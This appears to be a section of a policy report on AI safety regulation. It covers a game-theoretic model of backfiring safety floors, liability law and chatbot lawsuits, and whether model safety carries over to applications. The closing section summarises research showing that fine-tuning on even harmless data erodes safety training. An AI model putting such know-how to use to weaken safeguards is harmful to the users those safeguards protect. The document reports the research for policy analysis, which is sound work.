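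U<sub>G</sub> = δrβ<sub>1</sub> − c<sub>0</sub>β<sub>0</sub>²

U<sub>D</sub> = (1 − δ)rβ<sub>1</sub> − c<sub>1</sub>(β<sub>1</sub> − β<sub>0</sub>)²

where c<sub>0</sub> and c<sub>1</sub> measure how expensive safety is for each company.

The application developer moves last, so its decision is the easier one to work out. It adds safety until the next bit would cost more than its share of the extra revenue, and goes further only if the floor makes it:

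β<sub>1</sub> = max(θ<sub>D</sub>, β<sub>0</sub> + (1 − δ)r / 2c<sub>1</sub>)

If that would lose money, it leaves.

The model developer can predict this response, and has two options worth considering. It can invest what it would have invested without any rule, δr / 2c<sub>0</sub>, if its own floor allows that. Or it can do the minimum, which means meeting its own floor and leaving the application developer just enough profit to stay in the market:

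β<sub>0</sub> = max(θ<sub>G</sub>, θ<sub>D</sub> − √((1 − δ)rθ<sub>D</sub> / c<sub>1</sub>))

It takes whichever option earns more, and leaves if both lose money.

### A worked case

Suppose c<sub>0</sub>, c<sub>1</sub> and r all equal 1, in arbitrary units, and the companies split revenue equally. Most of the results below are not in the paper but follow from the formulas above.

With no rule, each company adds 0.25 and final safety is 0.5. Each receives 0.25 in revenue and spends 0.0625, for a profit of 0.1875.

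Now suppose the regulator sets a floor of 0.49 for the application alone. The model developer can invest nothing and still collect 0.245, half the revenue from a product with safety of 0.49, at no cost. The application developer has to supply all 0.49 itself and is left with a profit of about 0.005. It accepts because leaving would earn it nothing. Final safety drops from 0.5 to 0.49.

| Rule | Model developer adds | Application developer adds | Final safety | Model developer's profit | Application developer's profit |
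|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Application 0.38 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| Application 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Application 0.49, model 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Model 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| Application 1 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
| Application 1, model 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

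Application floors between 0.375 and 0.5 reduce safety. A floor below 0.375 changes nothing, because half of the revenue from a barely compliant product is worth less to the model developer than the 0.1875 it earns by investing normally. From 0.5 upwards, a product that complies is at least as safe as before. Safety falls most with a floor just above 0.375, which cuts it by a quarter. The range depends on how the companies split revenue. If the model developer keeps 80%, floors from about 0.30 to 0.5 reduce safety, and if it keeps 20%, only those from 0.45 to 0.5 do.

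A floor for the model prevents backfiring if it is high enough. With the application floor at 0.49, the model floor has to be about 0.24, which is almost what the model developer would have chosen anyway. A lower model floor of 0.1 leaves final safety at 0.49, although the application developer's profit recovers to about 0.09 because it has to add less safety itself.

A strict rule for the application alone (a floor of 1) produces just as much safety as strict rules for both companies. The model developer has to invest 0.29, because otherwise the application developer would leave the market and the model developer would earn nothing. However, the application developer makes no profit, so any cost outside the game, such as legal fees, would drive it out of the market. The two companies together also spend 0.59 on safety instead of 0.5, because costs rise steeply when one company makes most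 of the investment. The argument for two floors is therefore strongest where a regulator cannot set a strict floor for applications or wants small application developers to survive.

In the same row, the model developer earns 0.414 when the law sets strict standards for applications and none for models, and 0.25 when both companies must meet strict minimum standards. This suggests that a developer would lobby for rules that cover only applications.

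### Why some weak floor always backfires

The first theorem covers every version of the game with quadratic costs in which both companies would invest in safety and performance even without a rule. In each version, some minimum safety standard that applies only to the application backfires.

The proof starts with a floor set a tiny amount, ε, below the final safety that the companies would reach without a rule. If the model developer then reduces its effort by 2ε, the application developer would like to let final safety fall by the full 2ε. The floor limits the fall to ε, so the application developer has to supply the other ε.

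Before the rule, the model developer had invested up to the point where its last bit of effort cost as much as it earned. If it now cuts effort by 2ε, safety falls by ε, so the developer saves about twice as much as it loses in revenue. In the worked case, it saves about ε and loses 0.5ε. A larger cut may be more profitable, but this one is enough to show that the developer will abandon its old strategy.

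If the model developer changes its strategy in response to the rule, final safety must fall. Any outcome in which the application developer exceeds the floor was already available before the rule, and the model developer liked its original choice at least as much. It would therefore change its strategy only if the application developer will now do exactly what the floor requires, and the floor is below the old level of safety.

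The theorem's statement seems to contain a slip, both in the June 2025 version by Laufer and colleagues and in the July 2026 publication. It sets the floor just below the model's unregulated safety (0.25 in the worked example), but the proof requires a floor just below the final product's (0.5). A floor of 0.24 would change nothing, because the application developer adds 0.25 anyway.

### How two floors can raise both profits

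The second theorem starts from the same unregulated outcome and sets both minimum standards slightly above it, so that each company has to add ε more effort. Each company pays for its own extra effort and receives a share of the revenue from both. Its share of the revenue from its own extra effort roughly covers the cost, so its share from the other company's extra effort is profit.

The companies could not get this result by promising each other to do more. Once the model developer has made its extra investment, the application developer earns most by going back to its usual 0.25. The model developer can foresee this, so it never makes the extra investment. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both players would gain by cooperating but each does better by not cooperating. Laufer and colleagues describe regulation as a **commitment device** because each company can rely on the other to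 do its part when the law requires it.

Laufer's article asks for "appropriately calibrated" requirements, and the worked case gives this some meaning. Suppose the law requires final safety s and makes the model developer supply half of it. Each company then earns

0.5s − s²/4

This is more than the unregulated 0.1875 whenever s is between 0.5 and 1.5. It peaks at 0.25 for each company when s = 1, where safety is double the unregulated level. At s = 2 it reaches zero, and above that nobody sells the product. The division of effort also matters, because with a final floor of 1, both companies gain only if the model floor is between about 0.44 and 0.56.

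A regulator would struggle to hit these ranges, since nobody measures the safety of a triage assistant on a scale from 0 to 2. At a minimum, it has to know how safe products would be without the rule, because a floor is weak or strong relative to that level. A cautious regulator that turns current practice into law, minus a small margin for error, will choose a floor in or near the harmful range. The baseline yardstick poses this risk, since at the invented hospital it allows 60 misses a year when the product already has only 40.

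One objection is that the companies could write the minimum standards into their own contract. If a regulator can measure safety well enough to enforce a minimum, a customer presumably can too. Laufer and colleagues assume that the contract only divides revenue in fixed shares, and they say their second result can be read as a sign that such contracts are not the best available. A large buyer might well get a safety guarantee by contract, but a start-up may lack the bargaining power. The two companies also don't have to consider the patients when they agree on terms.

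### Counting harm to patients

The game includes only what buyers pay for safety. If a missed stroke also harms a patient who has no say in the purchase, that harm affects neither company's profit. Laufer and colleagues leave it out, but it is easy to add to the worked case.

Suppose that each unit of safety prevents harm to outsiders worth h, on top of the 1 that buyers pay. With effort split equally, the total benefit to the companies and outsiders is

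(1 + h)s − s²/2

which is highest at s = 1 + h. With h = 0 the best floor is 1, the one the companies would choose for themselves. With h = 0.25 it rises to 1.25, and each company still earns about 0.23, more than with no rule. With h = 0.5 it is 1.5, where the companies earn exactly what they would without regulation and have no reason to support it. With h = 1 it is 2, and all the profit is gone. For anything higher, the regulator would have to accept less than the ideal level of safety, subsidise the work or see the product disappear.

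So a minimum standard that both companies welcome may well be too low. Their agreement is good evidence that the standard solves the problem between them, but no evidence that it protects patients enough.

### Adding performance

In the full game each company also invests in performance, α, such as the quality of the assistant's summaries. Revenue becomes r<sub>α</sub>α<sub>1</sub> + r<sub>β</sub>β<sub>1</sub>, and a company that adds α of performance and β of safety pays

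c<sub>αα</sub>α² + 2c<sub>αβ</sub>αβ + c<sub>ββ</sub>β²

The middle term represents how the two goals interact. If c<sub>αβ</sub> is positive, the goals interfere with each other, as when training a model to refuse dangerous requests makes it less helpful with ordinary ones. If c<sub>αβ</sub> is negative, investing in one makes the other cheaper.

The backfiring theorem holds if, for each company,

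c<sub>αβ</sub> < min(√(c<sub>αα</sub>c<sub>ββ</sub>), c<sub>αα</sub>r<sub>β</sub> / r<sub>α</sub>, c<sub>ββ</sub>r<sub>α</sub> / r<sub>β</sub>)

This condition means that safety and performance must not interfere with each other so badly that a company would drop one of them. The theorem on shared gains also limits how strongly they can help each other, by replacing c<sub>αβ</sub> with its absolute value. Where they strongly help each other, the market may already reward investing in both, and raising the minimum standards may not increase profits.

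Laufer and colleagues ran two main sets of simulations, both with costs and revenue set to 1 and no interaction between the goals. In the first, they solved the game for 105,651 pairs of floors, with revenue split equally. Safety fell in one region of these pairs, and both profits rose in another. Without interaction, the harmful application floors range from 0.375 to 0.5, as in the simple game.

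In the second set, of 49,686 games, the companies negotiated the revenue split after learning the rule. Laufer and colleagues settled the negotiation in three ways, maximising the sum of the two profits, their product or the smaller of the two. Some floors backfired under all three, but the range was narrow and the loss of safety was modest. Floors that helped both companies were more common, and total profit was highest with floors of 0.5 for the model and 1 for the application. These results come from one set of equations with convenient numbers, so they do not indicate how often real rules would backfire.

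### What the published version added

The version in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* keeps both theorems, but Laufer and colleagues now call them "existence results" and warn against reading them as policy prescriptions. The game shows that backfiring can happen under certain incentives, but it does not help a government choose between, say, taxes and product liability.

They also looked for similar cases outside AI, because few effects of AI safety rules can be observed yet. One is a pair of US court rulings from the 1990s. CompuServe, which did not moderate its users' posts, was not liable for them, but Prodigy, which hired moderators, was. Congress passed Section 230, which shields internet services from such liability, partly because it worried that services would stop moderating. The rulings did discourage safety work, but because Prodigy's own effort made it liable,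 whereas a company in the game cuts its effort because another company has to make up for it.

Amazon's delivery contractors are a closer match. Investigations documented fatal crashes involving these firms and the pressure they faced from Amazon's strict financial and managerial policies. Amazon denies liability and argues that the contractor is responsible. This looks like a large company leaving safety to a smaller one, but it does not show that giving contractors safety duties backfired. That would require deliveries to be more dangerous than if contractors had no such duties. Labour regulators have proposed "joint employment", which makes both companies responsible for protecting workers and resembles setting minimum standards for each layer.

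### If buyers do not pay for safety

The game assumes that a safer product earns more, which car makers used to doubt. *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) recounts that Ford offered seat belts for an extra $9 in 1956 as part of a safety campaign led by Robert McNamara. Henry Ford II reportedly complained that "McNamara is selling safety, but Chevrolet is selling cars," and the campaign gave Ford no competitive edge.

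If buyers pay nothing for safety, companies in the game invest nothing in it without a rule. A floor then can't backfire, because safety can't fall any lower. As buyers pay less for safety, the range of floors that backfire shrinks proportionally. If they pay half as much per unit of safety, that range is about 0.19 to 0.25.

The shared gains also shrink if buyers pay for performance but not for safety, because any safety requirement then only adds costs for both companies. With equal effort, they could afford final safety of up to about 0.87 out of their profits from performance, but they would oppose every step towards it. The optimistic half of the theory therefore depends, like the pessimistic half, on the assumption that buyers pay for safety.

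Hospitals probably lie somewhere in between. They do not want to be sued over a missed stroke, so they have some reason to pay for a safer assistant. But a purchasing manager comparing two assistants may have no reliable figures on how often each misses an emergency, and so may not be able to tell which is safer.

### If one company cannot make up for the other

In the game, the application developer can fill any gap that the model developer leaves. Hal Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* (2004) calls this the total-effort case, because the result depends only on the sum of everyone's work. In the weakest-link case, the result depends on whoever does least. The usual example is a city wall, which an attacker will attack at its lowest point.

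Many triage errors fit the total-effort case, because a nurse can catch a wrong label. Others are closer to the weakest-link case. When a patient has a stroke, the model has to recognise it and the software has to move the patient to the front of the queue, so even excellent queueing software cannot help if the model misses the stroke.

Backfiring disappears if the worked case is changed so that final safety equals the smaller of the two efforts. With no rule, each company's effort is 0.25, so final safety is also 0.25 (not comparable with the earlier 0.5). Now suppose a rule requires final safety of 0.3 but binds only the application developer. That developer cannot comply if the model developer's effort is below 0.3, so it would leave the market. The model developer therefore raises its effort to 0.3, and each company earns 0.06, slightly less than the 0.0625 it earned without the rule.

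A rule for the application alone is enough here if it covers the safety of the finished product. If it covers only the application developer's own work, such as by requiring more human reviewers, the model stays at 0.25 and the extra effort achieves nothing. The companies also no longer have a reason to want two minimum standards. Neither was relying on the other to do more, so the market already gave them the highest profits they could both have.

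A third possibility is that work on the application does not reduce the risk at all. For example, someone may seek help with a biological weapon directly from the model, and only a standard for the model addresses that risk.

### Enforcement and competition

Laufer and colleagues assume that companies always obey the floors or leave the market. Suppose instead that the application developer can break the rule and pay a fine if caught. In the worked case with a floor of 0.49 and no investment by the model developer, the application developer earns about 0.005 if it obeys and 0.0625 if it ignores the rule and adds its usual 0.25. It will break the rule unless the fine, multiplied by the chance of getting caught, is more than about 0.058.

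A model developer that knows enforcement is weak will invest just enough in safety to make obeying the rule worthwhile for the application developer, and final safety will still be 0.49. But if the model developer mistakenly expects strict enforcement and invests nothing, and the application developer then ignores the rule, final safety is only 0.25, half the level with no rule. A regulator that announces a minimum standard it cannot enforce may therefore do more damage than the theorem implies.

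In the published version, by contrast, Laufer and colleagues think competition between model developers could plausibly reduce backfiring, because application developers would choose suppliers that had invested enough in safety. For example, an application developer that earns 0.005 with a supplier that has invested nothing would earn 0.09 with one that had invested 0.1 and took the same share of revenue. But the application developer has to be able to tell the two suppliers apart, and application developers often cannot find the flaws in a model they buy.

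Backfiring may be worse when many applications are built on one model, because a weak rule can reduce safety more when the model developer would have done more voluntarily. If the worked case is extended to three identical applications with separate revenues, the model developer earns money from all three, so with no rule it invests 0.75 and each product reaches safety of 1. An application floor of 0.65 would cut each product's safety to 0.65.

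Free-riding stops if one company builds both the model and the application. In the worked case, a single owner would choose a final safety of 1 without any rule. But OpenAI makes both ChatGPT Health and the model behind it, so free-riding can't explain that service's poor triage results, and preventing free-riding would not be enough to make triage safe.

### The case for weak rules anyway

Some supporters of strict regulation still want weak rules in the meantime. In *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?*, Michael Dickens (2026) favors an international ban on superintelligent AI until it can be proven safe. A ban would need a great deal of political support, and light-touch rules may be easier to pass first. Dickens considers how these rules could reduce the risk of extinction, as well as their downsides.

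Laufer and colleagues' theorem about weak regulation applies to a minimum safety level set at or below what companies already achieve. Light-touch rules do not necessarily set one. For example, a law that makes developers publish test results or report accidents sets no minimum, so it gives a model developer no assurance that its customers will make up for safety work it leaves undone. Such a law may even help those customers choose a safer supplier.

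A weak floor can also be worth having if it makes a strict one easier to adopt later. To enforce it, a regulator has to hire engineers, collect data and learn how products fail. The floor also sets a precedent, and legislators may find it easier to raise an existing number than to create a new duty. In the worked case, the 0.38 floor loses 0.12 of safety for each year it is in force. If it brought a strict floor of 1 forward by one year, the 0.5 gained that year would offset about four years of losses.

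The calculation assumes that the strict floor will be adopted. A weak rule can also make that less likely, because politicians may consider the problem solved and companies may defend a rule that suits them. The model developer already earns 0.245 under the 0.49 floor and would earn only 0.25 under floors of 0.5 and 1, so it has little reason to support the change. The application developer has much more to gain, but it is often the smaller company and has less influence.

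A regulator that can only get a weak rule passed can still choose whom it binds. In the game, a minimum standard for the model alone never backfires, however low, because the application developer moves second and cannot leave the safety work to anyone else. Adding a minimum standard for the model close to current practice would also remove most of the danger from a weak application standard, and would add almost no burden for a responsible model developer.

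## The view that liability law should set the standard

Supporters of liability would have courts decide how safe an AI product must be, case by case, after someone is injured. A company that is careless or sells a defective product must pay for the resulting harm, so it has a reason to work out for itself how much to spend on safety. Nobody has to set a safety level in advance for the model or the application.

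### The case for leaving it to courts

The economist Steven Shavell set out the main argument in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). A company usually knows more than a regulator about how its product could injure people and what prevention would cost. A regulator that knows less will demand too much of some companies and too little of others. Courts also deal only with cases in which someone says they were hurt, while a regulator has to inspect safe companies too.

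Arbel says AI companies contain "countless pockets of local knowledge" that regulators in Washington do not have. A jury in a triage case could see the patient's message, the label the assistant proposed and any emails in which engineers discussed the fault. The patient could also sue the hospital, the application developer and the model developer together, so none of them would escape liability just because a rule named someone else.

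*Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (Axios, 2026) points out that the prospect of paying damages gives a company a reason to look for risks before release. This weakens Coglianese and Crum's objection that liability comes only after the harm.

Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the White House's former lead adviser on AI, think existing liability law would work better than new rules. But she finds few precedents on how careful an AI company has to be, or on who pays when a developer and a user both shaped what the model did.

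### How negligence and product liability define the standard

Under **negligence**, a company must pay if it failed to take reasonable care and the failure caused an injury. Courts may use the Hand formula to decide what was reasonable, and they also look at what other companies do and at regulations. In most US states, breaking a safety law can establish negligence, while obeying one is usually only evidence of care. Arbel adds that voluntary best practices can become the standard of reasonable care, which would let careful companies raise the standard for others.

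Under **product liability**, the court examines the product instead of the company's conduct. US law recognises three kinds of defect: a flaw in an individual unit, a dangerous design and an inadequate warning. Flaws in individual units rarely matter for software because every copy is the same. For a design defect, many courts require the injured person to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. Other courts ask whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) describes an argument based on this second test in the suit that the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, brought against OpenAI.

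Lawyers call product liability "strict" because the injured person does not have to prove carelessness. In design cases, strict liability is closer to negligence than the name implies, because a court that compares alternative designs weighs costs and benefits much as it would in a negligence case.

Suppose a man having a stroke types a hurried, misspelled account of his symptoms. The triage assistant suggests labeling his case non-urgent. The nurse, who has a minute to check the label, agrees. The delay leaves the man disabled, with losses of $2 million.

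In a negligence case, the plaintiff could argue that the application developer tested only tidy notes, that the model developer knew spelling affected its model's medical answers but warned nobody, and that the hospital gave the nurse too little time. A jury might assign 50% of the fault to the application developer, 30% to the model developer and 20% to the hospital. It would judge each organisation by what it could reasonably have done, so model and application developers would be held to different standards without a legislature having to write them.

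In a product liability case, the plaintiff could point to the hypothetical competitors that use a second model to check every non-urgent label. This is good evidence that the application had a reasonable alternative design. It is much weaker evidence about the model, because someone other than its developer chose to use it for triage.

### When the model is a component

US courts have long had to decide when the maker of a part is responsible for someone else's product. Many follow section 5 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a summary of the law that the American Law Institute published in 1998. Under this **component parts doctrine**, the supplier of a component is liable in two situations:

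1. The component is itself defective, and the defect causes the harm.
2. The supplier substantially participates in integrating the component into the design of the product, the integration makes the product defective, and that defect causes the harm.

The maker of the finished product is liable for its defects in either situation, even if it bought the faulty part. Under the doctrine, suppliers do not have to study every product their customers make. A company that sells a sound electric motor, for example, does not have to check the design of each machine that uses it.

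The outcome of the stroke patient's claim depends on where the fault lies. If the application developer's software cut off his message before the sentence about his numb arm, the model developer is probably not liable. If the model read the whole message and misjudged it because of the spelling, he could argue that the model itself was defective. The model developer would reply that it sold a general tool, never promised accurate triage and told customers to test it for their own uses. Courts have little experience deciding what counts as a defect in a product with no particular purpose.

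If the model developer's engineers had helped the start-up design the assistant, he could use the second route. That gives model developers an unfortunate incentive not to help medical customers, because a developer that helps takes on more legal risk than one that only sells access.

### The EU's new directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) settles some of these questions. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, so an assistant sold in November 2026 stays under the 1985 rules. It treats software as a product, including software used over the internet. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

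Under the directive, the maker of a defective component is liable alongside the maker of the finished product if the component made the product defective and the product's maker integrated it or agreed to its integration. A general-purpose model inside a triage assistant would probably count as a component. As in the United States, the component maker has a defence if the fault lies in the finished product's design or in instructions from that product's maker. The stroke patient's claims over the cut-off message and the misspelled one would therefore have roughly the same outcomes under the directive as under US law.

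It helps him more with proof. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the company refuses or if it has broken a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of injury. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, he may only have to show that a defect, or its link to his injury, is likely. The companies can rebut these presumptions.

When both companies are liable, he can recover the full amount from either. Neither can limit by contract what it owes him, but they can mostly decide between themselves who bears the cost in the end.

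The EU's Product Liability Directive has gaps. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, so a start-up that built on such a model could be the only company an injured person can sue under the directive. It covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, so it would not help someone whose loan application a model wrongly rejected. National law still governs negligence claims, because the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

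### What US courts have decided about chatbots

The most important ruling on model suppliers so far came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. A 14-year-old boy in Florida died by suicide, and his mother, who says he had become obsessed with a chatbot on Character.AI, sued the company, its founders and Google. According to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, Character.AI argued that product liability did not apply because its chatbot was software and not a tangible good.

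In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the case proceed. The law firm Winston & Strawn (2025) explains that the court treated the app as a product to the extent that the alleged defects were in its design. A claim about the ideas a chatbot expresses might therefore fail where a claim about missing age checks would not.

The judge also let the mother sue Google as the maker of a component. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* (Goldman, 2025) lists the allegations supporting that claim, including that Google first built the underlying model and "substantially participated" in integrating its models into the app. Google told Law360 that it did not create, design or manage the app "or any component part of it" (*Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*).

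The ruling shows that a court can apply the component parts doctrine to a language model. But a judge at that stage must assume the allegations are true, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any trial. Google's alleged role was also much larger than that of a company that sells access to its model on standard terms. The ruling is therefore weak evidence that the triage assistant's model supplier would be liable.

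The suits against OpenAI have produced even less law on this point. In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve of them (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026), which puts them before one judge but does not decide whether ChatGPT is a product. In April a federal judge refused to pause another suit, over a man who killed his mother and himself, but that dispute was about overlap with a state case (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). OpenAI has since asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss three suits over a mass shooting, arguing in part that ChatGPT is not a product (Law360, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*).

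Some newer cases are closer to triage. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports on a man who says ChatGPT's advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. Another suit concerns the death of a woman with epilepsy, whose parents allege that ChatGPT had designed a schedule for reducing her medication. Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), they mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims of safety, and their examples of harm include dangerous medical advice.

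Because OpenAI makes both the model and ChatGPT, none of these suits is likely to establish when a model supplier is liable for another company's application. They could still establish what reasonable care means for a chatbot, even if courts decide that ChatGPT is not a product. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* notes that the plaintiffs in a California case about social media won on negligence although the judge had ruled that the platforms were not products.

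### Bills that would set federal liability

Congress could settle whether AI is a product. The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill from 2025, would let people sue AI developers on grounds including defective design and inadequate warnings. The bill would also extend liability to deployers that substantially alter or misuse a system, according to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*. Under the bill's text on congress.wiki, courts could infer a defect from the kind of accident that defects ordinarily cause, which would help a patient who cannot say what went wrong inside the model.

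Other proposals differ on who should be liable. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) describes a discussion draft from March 2026 that would put a duty of care on both developers and deployers. The federal policy framework that The Fulcrum summarises would instead protect developers when a third party misuses their tools. That protection is in tension with Bessent and Sacks's support for liability, since misuse is one of the main dangers of general-purpose models.

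In October, after several incidents involving AI agents, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced a bill that would make developers and operators liable for hacking by their agents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Representative Lori Trahan released a draft proposal that would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

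### Companies that cannot pay, and contracts

A company may owe more in damages than it can pay. Suppose the application developer in the stroke case owes its 50% share, or $1 million, but has only $100,000 and no insurance. In a state where each defendant pays only its own share, the patient gets $1.1 million of his $2 million. Where liability is **joint and several**, he can collect the rest from the model developer or the hospital.

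Joint liability would give a model developer good reason to check that its medical customers are competent and insured. It might also lead the developer to refuse all small customers, which would protect patients from the worst start-ups but also exclude some of the best.

A model developer can try to avoid paying its $600,000 share through a contract in which the application developer, the smaller company, agrees to cover its legal costs and damages. A model developer that expects this to work has little reason to fix the fault. The arrangement fails if the application developer goes bankrupt, but by then the model developer has already decided how much to spend on safety.

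The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group focused on AI risk, has drafted a model state law that would void such contracts. The law would also treat the developer of a frontier model as its manufacturer unless another company had substantially and unforeseeably altered the model. A developer could be liable for an application it did not know existed, though its final share of the liability would depend on how much it contributed to the harm.

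### Harms that courts would miss

Proving cause is often the hardest part of a case. In the Raine suit, OpenAI argues that ChatGPT directed the teenager to seek help more than 100 times and that he had shown signs of risk for years before using it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The stroke patient would have to show that faster treatment would probably have prevented his disability. If it would have given him only a 40% chance of avoiding the disability, he would get nothing under the traditional rule, although some states allow damages for a lost chance.

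A small fault in a widely used model is even harder to sue over. In the earlier example, a new version of the model raised missed emergencies from 40 to 44 a year at each of 500 hospitals. If 1 in 20 of the extra misses causes a serious harm worth $2 million, the new version does $200 million of damage a year. But the chance that the new version caused any one patient's missed emergency is 4 in 44, or about 9%. A civil court normally requires more than 50%, so every patient could lose a claim that relied on these figures alone.

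No company could pay for the largest harms. A developer worth $500 billion that causes $5 trillion of damage can pay at most a tenth of it, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it far too little reason to be careful. The Future of Life Institute has a second model law that would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm and exempt the companies that deploy their models. Victims would not have to prove a defect, but a developer still could not pay more than it is worth.

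### Using liability and regulation together

In a second paper from 1984, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, Shavell showed why a government may want to use both liability and regulation. Regulators cannot tell which companies are most dangerous. Liability gives those companies a reason to take more care, but not a strong enough one, because some victims never sue and some companies cannot pay the damages. A minimum standard set by regulation partly makes up for this. The standard should generally be lower than it would be without liability, since the threat of lawsuits leads the more dangerous companies to exceed it.

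An invented example shows how this works. A triage company spends x on safety each year, in units of $100,000, and the remaining expected harm is h / x. Half of the companies serve walk-in clinics, where h is 4, and half serve emergency departments, where h is 28. The total cost to society from each company is

x + h / x

which is lowest when x = √h. The clinic company should therefore spend $200,000 and the emergency company about $529,000. A regulator that cannot tell them apart has to use the average h of 16, which gives a floor of $400,000 for both.

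Suppose patients can sue and recover half the harm on average. Each company then minimises x + 0.5h / x, and the emergency company spends $374,000 even without a floor. The regulator can therefore set the floor at $200,000, to suit the clinic company alone.

| Policy | Clinic company spends | Emergency company spends | Total cost of safety and harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor of $400,000, no liability | $400,000 | $400,000 | $1.60 million |
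| Liability, no floor | $141,000 | $374,000 | $1.55 million |
| Liability and a floor of $200,000 | $200,000 | $374,000 | $1.52 million |
| Floor of $200,000 that gives immunity | $200,000 | $200,000 | $2.00 million |

The last row bears on a popular compromise, in which companies get immunity from lawsuits in return for steps such as outside audits and disclosure. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) describes proposals of this kind. If meeting a low standard earned immunity, the emergency company would cut its spending to the minimum needed to meet it, and the result would be worse than under either policy alone. A legislature that offers immunity should therefore set a standard as strict as the one it would want if nobody could sue.

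Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson reached a similar conclusion in 1990 by considering companies' uncertainty about what a court will find negligent. The second nurse in the earlier example costs $800,000 a year and prevents one of two serious harms, each worth $2 million. If the hospital expects to lose 25% of cases without the nurse and 20% with one, hiring the nurse cuts its expected damages from $1 million to $400,000. That saving is less than the nurse's cost, even though the nurse is worth hiring. If the hospital instead expected to lose 80% of cases without the nurse and 10% with one, it would save $3 million and might pay more than the $2 million the protection is worth.

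They found that a regulatory floor can correct the inefficiency that such uncertainty causes, and that the floor should be lower than it would be if the regulator relied on it alone. The finding applies well to AI at the moment, because courts have decided little about what careful developers do.

A low floor makes sense only where lawsuits work. In the triage example, if patients recovered damages for less than about 36% of the harm, the best floor would return to $400,000, the same as with no liability. This suggests a fairly low floor for an insured application developer whose errors a hospital can trace. Model developers need a higher one for faults that do a little harm at each of many hospitals and for catastrophes that no company could pay for.

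Neither paper covers the case of two companies that can each leave safety work to the other. If a low minimum standard applies only to the application developer, the model developer may still cut back on safety work, unless it expects courts to make it pay for the faults it left in the model.

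## Whether safety shown for a model carries over to an application

How much a safety standard for models can achieve depends on whether a model that tests safe stays safe inside a product. If it does, one test by the model developer helps protect the customers of every application built on the model. Otherwise, each application needs its own test.

Laufer and colleagues' game assumes that safety carries over in full, because the application developer starts from the model's level of safety and can only add to it. In practice, application developers change the model or its inputs. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, rank the usual changes from light to deep. The lightest is writing instructions for an unmodified model. A company can also adjust settings, such as how random the answers are, or supply its own documents for the model to draw on. Fine-tuning goes deeper, and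 distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one, goes deepest. They argue that the more a company customises a model, the more its own work determines the output.

### Fine-tuning can weaken safeguards by accident

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi et al., 2023) provided early evidence that training a model further on ordinary, harmless data could weaken its safeguards, though less than a deliberate attack did. Qi and colleagues concluded that even a model with impeccable safety at the start would not necessarily keep it after fine-tuning.

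*Beyond Token-Level Guidance* (2026) reports that researchers have since found the same effect in several families of models and in models adapted to biomedicine, finance and law. It gives two reasons. New training can erase some of what a model learned in safety training. Safety training is also often shallow, mainly affecting the first few words of an answer, so a small change there can undo much of it.

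*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites several studies in which 100 harmless training examples were enough to degrade safety severely. The invented hospital sees more patients than that in a day. A model developer that screens its customers' training data for harmful material would not flag 100 routine decisions by nurses, because they are harmless.

*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared medical models with general ones for controlling a robot that assists patients, and found that medical training had no significant overall safety benefit. UltraMedical became consistently safer, Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe became less safe, and the result for MedGemma depended on the size of the model. The paper's explanation is that training on clinical questions rewards a model for following instructions, which may make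 it less likely to refuse. UltraMedical's result suggests that a careful company can avoid this, but a hospital could not identify such a company from its models' scores on medical exams.

Repairing the damage that fine-tuning does to a model's safety may only partly work. In an example from *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026), a fine-tuned model described a skydiving scene unrelated to the picture it was shown. An AI judge scored the answer 95 for misalignment. After further training on harmless data, the model's answer to the same prompt scored 55 and was still judgmental and stereotyped.

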